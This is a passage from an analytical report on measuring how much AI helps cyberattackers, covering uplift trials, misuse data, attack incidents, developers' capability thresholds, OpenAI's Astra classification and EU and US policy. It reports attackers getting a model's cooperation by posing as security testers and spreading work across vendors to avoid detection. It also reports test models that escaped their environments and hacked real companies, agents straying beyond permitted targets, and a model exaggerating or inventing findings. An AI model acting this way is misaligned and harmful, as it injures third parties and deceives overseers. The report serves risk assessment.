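| RAND re-test, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | As above |

The results are consistent with the idea that a low Cybench score indicates little help for unskilled attackers, and that a model with a very high score can complete simple attack chains. But they do not show that Cybench predicts uplift. The table has no model with a score between 38% and 96%, and people moved from chatbots to agents over the same period. RAND's challenges are also capture-the-flag tasks, like Cybench's, so a model that does well on Cybench should do well on them too.

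GPT-5, which has no score in this table, beat most human teams in live hacking competitions in 2025. But it was also one of the models in the RAND trial, where people with AI almost never completed the harder chains. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that people using a model don't automatically gain its ability to solve puzzles.

The trial was also too small to test the rise from 25% to between 30% and 35% that experts in the 2025 Cybench pilot expected at one step of an attack. Researchers would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, and about 1,250 in each group for a rise to 30%. The trial had 157 people in total, so its statistically insignificant result is compatible with both estimates.

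RAND did not design the trial to validate Cybench. A validation study would randomly assign people to models with different Cybench scores and test whether those given higher-scoring models did better. If RAND had split its AI group equally among the five models, each model would have had about 16 users, far too few for this comparison.

### A trial with AI agents

By late 2026, researchers had tested people working with an agent that can carry out commands itself. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses). In each pair, one person chosen at random could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network.

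Participants reported the weaknesses they had exploited or discovered, rather than searching for a flag. Experts checked the evidence and gave each valid finding one to eight points for severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | – |
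| Obtained a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant. With AI, 65% of people got into the internal network, compared with 15% without it. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for this 50-point difference runs from about 24 to 76 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but very unlikely to be zero.

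Several things could explain why this result is so much clearer than RAND's. The participants had penetration testing experience, and they used a newer model and an agent instead of a chatbot. Yu and colleagues also gave credit for partial success and chose a model that would not often refuse. Because the trials differed in all these ways at once, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Yu and colleagues also tested only one network and one model.

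Participants intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. In one case, the agent reported that it had nothing left to try. The participant told it to explore more widely, and the agent then got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

AI also made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with AI, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit. If real attackers who use the same model also take similar routes, defenders could stop many of them by fixing a few weaknesses, although attackers could switch models.

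Some of the agent's work was wrong or out of bounds. Experts rejected about 26% of the findings reported by people with AI, compared with about 19% for people without it. People with AI also made 505 attempts against forbidden targets, while those without it made eight. A criminal wouldn't be restricted to permitted targets, but so much extra activity might make an attack easier to notice.

### Who gains most from AI?

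The RAND results hint that novices gain more than people with technical skills, but Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, found the opposite. Its *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day competition in November 2025. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it.

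However, the teams were not random samples. Those that entered with AI agents may have differed from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the competition, so the comparison is weaker evidence of AI's effect than either randomised trial.

Skill at using AI may explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition with newly written puzzles. Some participants with little knowledge of hacking but a lot of experience with AI achieved competitive scores. Others gave the AI too little information, or kept asking the same question in the hope of a better answer. The study had no control group, so it could not measure uplift, but it suggests that trials should record participants' skill at using AI as well as their skill at hacking.

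*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied one main subject, a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience, who solved four of five competition tasks with an AI hacking tool. This shows that such a result is possible, but a single case cannot show how common it is.

### When the model can do the attack alone

Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same puzzles without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and its model usage cost about $96. It avoided the poor instructions that had held many people back. A trial with novices would underestimate the threat in a case like this, because a novice could do better by letting the agent work alone.

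In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people working with AI did better than the AI agent alone at getting into the internal network, which is probably the measure that matters most to an attacker. Thirteen of 20 people with AI got in and the agent did not, although it found more weaknesses than the average person with AI. However, the agent had only one run, and even with a 30% chance of getting in, it would fail a single run 70% of the time. A stronger model might also need less help, since GPT-6.2 Astra later took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run.

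Uplift is still the right concept when a model works alone, because it compares what attackers achieve with and without AI, whoever does the work. The unskilled people in RAND's control group almost never completed the harder chains by themselves, and the re-test showed that an agent can complete them with hardly any supervision. These results suggest a very large uplift on those tasks for anyone who can get an equally capable agent to cooperate. To measure the uplift from each new agent, researchers can reuse the control group's results as long as the tasks stay the same, which is much cheaper than running a new trial.

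This shortcut is less reliable when people contribute something the agent lacks. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare people alone, agents alone and both together, preferably with several runs of the agent. They would also need to include defenders who can detect and counter the attack, as RAND recommends. RAND points out that AI may help defenders too. None of the trials measured how much it does, so even a precise estimate of how much AI helps attackers would not show how many more attacks succeed when defenders also use it.

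## What do real attacks reveal about uplift?

Unlike the trials, records of real attacks cover actual criminals and spies, the victims they chose, and defenders who may have responded. But nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI to see how it would have gone, so a record can show that attackers used AI and succeeded without measuring uplift.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a review of the evidence available to defenders, discusses several kinds of record, which differ in what they can establish:

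| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' logs | What attackers asked a model to do | Work done with other tools, and often whether the attack succeeded |
| Evidence from victims' systems | Which steps succeeded and what damage followed | Which steps AI carried out |
| Collections of published cases | That a kind of attack has happened | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
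| Aggregate statistics | Whether attacks are becoming more common | Why the number changed |

Investigators learn most when they can combine the logs with evidence from the victim. If they can examine only the victim's systems, they have to rely on signs that attackers can hide or fake, such as code that a language model probably wrote or actions too fast for a person.

This makes figures for the share of attacks that involve AI hard to verify. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* draws on a survey of breached companies, which can rarely see what tools the attacker used. Even a correct share would measure use of AI, not uplift. Suppose 200 of 1,000 successful attacks involved AI. The uplift could be anywhere from 1 (no effect), if all 200 would have succeeded without AI, to 1.25 (1,000 successes instead of 800), if all 200 would have failed.

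### What 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study included only accounts with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

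The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques involved and recorded 13,873 actions. Every one of the catalogue's 14 tactics appeared, but some were far more common than others:

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

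Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare tools and make them harder to detect, and much less to make decisions inside a victim's network. This gives some support to the 2025 Cybench pilot, which asked experts about malware development, one of the most common real uses.

Enforcement may partly explain the low figure for movement between machines. If Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still preparing an attack, the later stages will never appear in the logs. The owner may also carry out those stages by hand or with another company's model.

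In the second half of the year, requests shifted slightly towards live attacks. Actions related to developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 9%, while searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 9%.

### Why skill and breadth were poor guides

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker, including intent and technical skill. Another 35 reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm and what kind of access the attacker had to it. The last 30 reflect the actual or potential impact.

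Technical skill and the number of techniques were both only weakly correlated with the score. The correlation was 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, excluding the points for skill itself, and 0.27 for the number of techniques. Squaring these figures shows that skill can account for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7%.

The median account used AI for 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used AI for 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It differed from those accounts in having software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. A test of separate skills would probably miss that difference, which is a reason to test whole attack chains.

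Using AI to move between machines was the best single predictor of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring itself, because an attacker who uses a model inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for both the model's contribution and the impact.

The weak correlations call for caution for other reasons too. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates everything in a few words may look like a beginner, and such errors weaken a correlation. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided detection, so the sample may lack the people who would show most clearly whether skill matters. The result is good evidence that unskilled attackers can ask AI for dangerous kinds of help, but not that skill has little effect on the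 damage attackers do, because the score measures risk as Anthropic defines it and nobody has checked it against actual losses.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Most of the change was from low to medium risk. In a slightly earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, fewer than 1% were rated high or critical.

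### What Verizon's breach data add

That earlier version appears in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which also covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The breach data run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they predate Claude Mythos Preview and the other leading models of 2026.

Verizon asked whether attackers used AI for unusual techniques or familiar ones. MITRE lists known malicious programs and hacking tools, along with the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many listed programs could already perform each technique in the Anthropic data. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that only one listed program, or none, could perform.

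Of all the findings in the two datasets, this comes closest to showing what attackers could have done without AI. In most cases a suitable tool already existed, but a particular attacker may not have been able to get it, understand it or adapt it to a new victim. The finding makes it unlikely that AI was mainly producing new kinds of attack in 2025. It doesn't show how many more people could carry out existing kinds of attack with AI, or how much faster they could do so.

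Phishing allows a more direct comparison of AI use with results. It made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a victim's systems, but the share of breaches that began with phishing was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that writing messages was never the main obstacle.

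However, phishing's stable share of breaches is weak evidence that the number of phishing breaches is stable. If breaches of every kind doubled, phishing would still account for 16% of them but would cause twice as many. Verizon's totals cannot show whether the number has changed, because they depend on which organisations contribute data each year. The data also exclude fraud against individuals, where more fluent messages might help criminals more.

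### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attack as legitimate security testing. They chose the targets, and the model searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. The attackers approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or choosing which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

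Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures how the work was divided, not uplift. If people had to do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same number of attackers could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. That assumes the model's work was as useful as theirs, but Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results.

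The group relied mainly on standard, publicly available tools. It was well resourced, so it could presumably have assigned more people to the same attacks. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI saved labour, but weak evidence that it let the group break into anything it could not have before. Anthropic gives no figures for the group's earlier operations, so outsiders cannot calculate how much labour AI saved.

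### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. In its cyber cases, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious use of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises findings from Google's threat researchers on a separate case.

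| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Evidence about the attackers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware after defenders detected it, organised stolen data | Directed break-ins and refined the automated system | Public reports link it to an established group |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion collective | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | Set general goals; threatened to publish or sell the data | The collective was already known for large thefts |
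| One French-speaking political activist | Helped find weaknesses, develop attack code and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose the victims and the purpose | None about this person's earlier ability |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock and collected information | Took over during most break-ins | One student had worked at a security company |
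| Russian-speaking hackers in Google's report | Found flaws, wrote attack code and ran it without human involvement | Built and configured the system | None |

The activist is the most likely example of large uplift. Working alone, this person tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Anthropic concludes that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That may well be true of attackers in general, but this activist may already have been a capable hacker, since they were able to direct the building of specialised software.

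The same doubt applies to the students. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so they were not all beginners. Their group's AI system produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month, and it kept working while they were away. We cannot calculate an uplift ratio from that without knowing how many they would have found on their own.

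AI probably helped the Russian spies and the extortion group do things they could already do, but faster and on a larger scale. One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth but gives no times for similar attacks without AI.

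Speed can be misleading without such a comparison. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers linked to an AI hacking tool planted malicious files on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes. That is fast for a person typing commands, but ordinary automated scripts can work through several servers in minutes.

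Google's case had the least human involvement during the attack itself, and Google's researchers believe it was the first cyber attack that AI ran from start to finish. It left obvious traces, so the attackers may have gained speed but become easier to detect. More autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic investigated, a person directed every step.

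### Counting the published cases

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects publicly reported attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It includes break-ins and fraud that uses fake voices and videos.

| Year | Published cases | Cases in which AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

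The share of cases in the last column rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, about the time that AI agents became much better at simulated attacks. However, these are counts of reports, as the site warns, and investigators now look for AI more often and journalists are keener to write about it. Of the 289 cases since 2023, the site grades 146 as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

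Selection affects success rates even more. Of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate could be well below 80%, because investigators may discover successes more often than failures. Suppose ten of 100 attempts succeed, and investigators discover 40% of the successes but only 3% of the failures. They will find about four successes and three failures, for an apparent success rate of 57% instead of 10%.

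### When models under test entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into real systems without any criminal instructing them to. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. By mid-September, Sanabria described weeks of news about models that had escaped their test environments and hacked companies without their developers' knowledge.

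Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from cybersecurity tests. The testers told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

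The victims' systems in these incidents were real, and nobody had planted a weakness in them for a model to find. At least some of the hacking ability that the tests measure therefore carries over to real targets.

These break-ins are much weaker evidence about how often skill shown in tests carries over to real systems. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to know how many test runs accidentally had internet access and how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter. A model with no set target may also come upon a badly protected system, whereas a spy needs to get into a particular one.

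The incidents also don't measure how much AI helps criminals. The models were working for their developers, with the developers' computing power and tools. A criminal would first have to obtain the model, get past its safeguards and direct it towards something profitable. The incidents point to a different danger, which is that a model may cause harm by misjudging the limits of its task, even if attackers get no uplift.

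### Zero-days, time to exploitation and ransomware

Uplift is hard to measure from the total number of attacks, even if AI helps attackers a lot, because it is the observed number divided by the number there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in a year. The uplift is about 1.08 if they would have risen to 1,200 without AI, but about 1.44 if they would have fallen to 900. A constant total of 1,000 would still mean an uplift of 1.25 if better defences would otherwise have reduced it to 800.

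**Exploited zero-days.** Google's later figures cast doubt on Sanabria's September observation that zero-day attacks were not increasing. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

The August figure is unlikely to be due to chance. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at an average rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But zero-days often come in groups, for example when one attacker uses several flaws together, so high months are more common than this calculation implies. The count also includes only attacks that defenders discover, and defenders had begun to use much better AI tools at about the same time. Some attackers may also have hurried to use flaws they already knew about before defenders could find and fix them. The rise is consistent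 with uplift, but one month's count is not enough to separate these causes.

**Time to exploitation.** Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI has helped shrink the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but it gives no yearly series. Any such series would depend on which events mark the start and end of that time. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, notes that attackers used 29% of 2025's known exploited vulnerabilities before they were publicly disclosed. Measured from disclosure, the delay for these is negative, and leaving them out or counting them as zero would change the average.

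The first published attack code is not a reliable end point either. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Measuring the time until the first code appeared would have given a very short delay, whether or not any attacker could use that code.

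Software flaws were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed, since about a third of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into systems involved exploiting flaws. But organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those under attack, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Even attackers with no new abilities would therefore have found more unfixed flaws to exploit.

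The share of breaches that involved ransomware rose from 44% to 48%, while the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Only 31% of victims paid, which is close to the baseline of about 30% that Murray, Quarks and colleagues used for extortion. There is no sign in these figures that AI had made criminals better at getting victims to pay by late 2025. The figures cannot rule it out, because victims may have improved their backups enough to cancel the effect.

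### What nobody sees

All these records omit undetected attacks, and most omit unreported ones. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. After many incidents, victims and their advisers also don't investigate deeply enough to tell whether AI was involved.

AI companies' logs are incomplete in a different way, because they do not cover models that attackers run on their own computers. Attackers can also divide the work between several companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part. Others make their activity look like a paying customer's. The French-speaking activist did this with stolen access keys throughout a month-long campaign.

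Stronger safeguards could widen the gap by pushing attackers towards downloadable models. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers use a company's models and 20 run downloaded ones. A year later, 40 use the company's models and 100 run downloaded ones. The company would see misuse fall by half, although the number of attackers using AI had risen by 40%. A decline in banned accounts is therefore poor evidence that attackers are getting less help from AI.

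The companies that hold the best data also decide what to publish. An AI company may want to show that it is vigilant or that its models are powerful, but it also has reason to avoid making its product look dangerous. A security firm may gain customers when a threat looks serious. Anthropic has been unusually open about misuse, but outside researchers cannot read the conversations behind its 832 accounts to grade the attackers themselves. They also lack comparable data from other developers, so they cannot tell whether attackers use Claude differently from other models.

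## How do companies and governments use these indicators?

Most leading AI companies decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes very good at hacking. They define a level of ability, called a threshold, and test new models against it. If a model passes the threshold and could enable serious harm, the company has to add stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before its own staff can keep using the model.

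The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies apply this rule to cyber attacks. The forum is an industry body, and it based the report on discussions among its member companies. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find its maximum ability; after adding them, to see how much they reduce that ability; and again close to release, in case later training has changed the model.

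### Thresholds for capability and for harm

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding zero-day vulnerabilities without human help. A harm threshold, which the forum calls a risk threshold, sets a limit on how likely or severe the damage may be. Capability thresholds are the most common type in companies' cyber rules.

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they don't measure risk. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in losses. If a new model raises the success rate to 6% and every group can use it, there will be ten more successful attacks a year, causing $2 million in losses. If safeguards limit access to ten groups, there will be one more, causing $200,000. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold gives the same result.

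The usual objection to setting limits on harm is that the estimates are still too uncertain to base decisions on. Suppose a company sets a limit of $100 million a year in extra damage, and its experts estimate $30 million, with a plausible range from $3 million to $300 million. The best guess is well under the limit, but the top of the range is three times the limit. Ranges this wide are realistic, because estimates from human and simulated experts in the study of nine risk models sometimes differed more than tenfold.

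The forum takes a similar view. It considers risk thresholds the most direct measure but hard to apply reliably. Compute thresholds, which are based on how much computing power a company used to train the model, are at the other extreme. They are easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. Capability thresholds fall between the two.

The reply is a good reason not to let a single damage estimate decide whether a company releases a model. Companies still need to think about harm, though, because choosing a capability threshold means guessing which capabilities are dangerous. If a company wrote that guess down as a rough estimate, others could challenge it. The company could then use harm estimates to set the threshold and capability tests to find out whether a model has reached it.

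### What the companies agree on

The forum's report lists its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. In shortened form, they include:

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
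| Meta | Takes over a well-protected company network automatically; two further thresholds cover zero-days and large-scale fraud |
| Microsoft, "High" | Gives low- to medium-skilled attackers meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

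The forum finds two ideas behind most of these: a model should count as dangerous if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up.

The companies have no shared definition of "significant" uplift or of a well-protected target. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the simulated network Zero Energy. If a Meta model did the same, Meta might conclude that the model had passed the first of Meta's thresholds, since the network had fairly strong security controls. But Meta's wording gives a fully updated network as its example, and Zero Energy lacked recent updates.

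The thresholds may miss some kinds of uplift. The forum notes that they generally do not address help for highly skilled attackers, who could do the most damage. It also leaves open how to count a small amount of help for a very large number of novices. In the nine risk models, phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in risk, yet an AI model could make such attacks much more common without crossing most of the thresholds in the table.

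Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently. Anthropic's describes an ability, such as discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or breaking into networks in ways that are hard to detect. The forum classes both as capability thresholds, but Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm. Hacking tests alone cannot show whether a model has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, because someone also has to estimate how much damage the extra ability would cause.

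Anthropic's evidence included public benchmarks such as Cybench, while Google DeepMind's evidence for Gemini 3 Pro came from its own hacking tasks and specialists' estimates of attackers' costs.

Companies are hard to compare because they mostly cite different benchmarks. The forum listed nine public benchmarks that appear in its members' documents, and only two of them appear in more than one company's documents. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cited Cybench, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems. The forum published the list in February 2026, the same month Anthropic declared Cybench saturated.

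The forum's members agree that a single test will rarely be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and checking whether the model performs certain tasks significantly better than other available resources. These tasks include planning attacks, developing complex malware, finding new zero-day exploits and attacking a well-protected target on its own. A Cybench score doesn't include a comparison with other resources. The forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

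### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", has two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either:

- Working without human help, it can discover unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in actual use, and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets.

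A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have specially protected against attack. Neither condition involves a human attacker or a baseline, so the level is based on what a model can do by itself.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, but it gave no scores. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

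OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because the model might meet the definition, before it had evidence that it did. Under a rule like this, a saturated test still matters because the company can no longer cite failures on that test to show that the model is below the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company had released its first model at the level below, High, only in February.

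OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence. The company had retired its own capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, because models had saturated them. It did not cite Cybench. It used four public benchmarks and two internal ones, along with tests that its own experts and the security company Irregular ran on real software. The main evidence was:

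| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 100% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench | Exploit 20 more recent V8 flaws | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol; also found and used two zero-days |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% with four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 targets, against one for Sol |
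| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system | Working exploits for both |
| Irregular's tests | Attack real software and devices | Several zero-days, but no success against fully hardened targets |

The benchmarks are good evidence that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but most do not test the definition directly. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, while the first condition is about unknown ones. OpenAI also suspects the perfect score is inflated. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by using another published flaw it recalled. Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing the definition, although Astra failed at more than half of the targets.

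**Real software.** The expert-led tests match the first condition best. OpenAI's specialists watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

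OpenAI still had to decide whether these results amounted to "many" hardened systems. Its system card mentions several expert-led tests, but OpenAI gave detailed results for only two targets and did not report how many attempts failed. Even two successes out of two would be weak evidence about hardened systems in general. A model that could break into only 22% of hardened systems would succeed against two chosen at random about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), and OpenAI did not describe its targets as a random sample.

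OpenAI also had to weigh its own successes against Irregular's tests, which produced no successes on fully hardened targets. The results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two may also have used different standards for "hardened".

For most of its biology tests, OpenAI names a score that would suggest a model has reached a given level. On one set of virology questions, that score is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. The system card gives no such score for the cyber tests. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave each kind of evidence, but the definition suggests that OpenAI based the classification mainly on the attacks on real software and on judgement, and less on benchmarks.

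The classification was probably sensible even if the evidence for "many" systems was thin. Calling a model Critical too early delays its release and inconveniences honest users, but doing so too late could let attackers use it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

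The model reached the threshold, but OpenAI still released it because the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI published no estimate of expected harm to support this judgment about risk. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but it still has to judge the remaining risk to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

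### Risk modelling in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks to society. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among four risks that every company signing the chapter must analyse.

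For each of these risks, the company describes scenarios in which harm could occur, evaluates its AI model and builds a risk model. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows companies to express these estimates in numbers, such as a probability distribution, or in words. A company could therefore comply without producing dollar estimates like those in the nine risk models.

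The Code requires companies to define risk levels in terms of capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk. This gives companies a reason to explain how a test result relates to harm. But the Code does not prescribe a particular hacking test or set a maximum score, so two companies could both comply while using different benchmarks and thresholds.

### What the United States delivered in August 2026

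On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The process was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

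The second was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

The deadline came less than a month after Constantin reported that leading models had outpaced the public benchmarks. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, and Axios reported no confirmation that the classified tests were ready.

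A day later, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's wording.

In Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency had had many conversations with leading AI companies by late August. He did not say whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model, and it was unclear whether the programme was fully operating.

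The White House had told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap because a company cannot recall these models once people have downloaded them, so testing before release is especially valuable.

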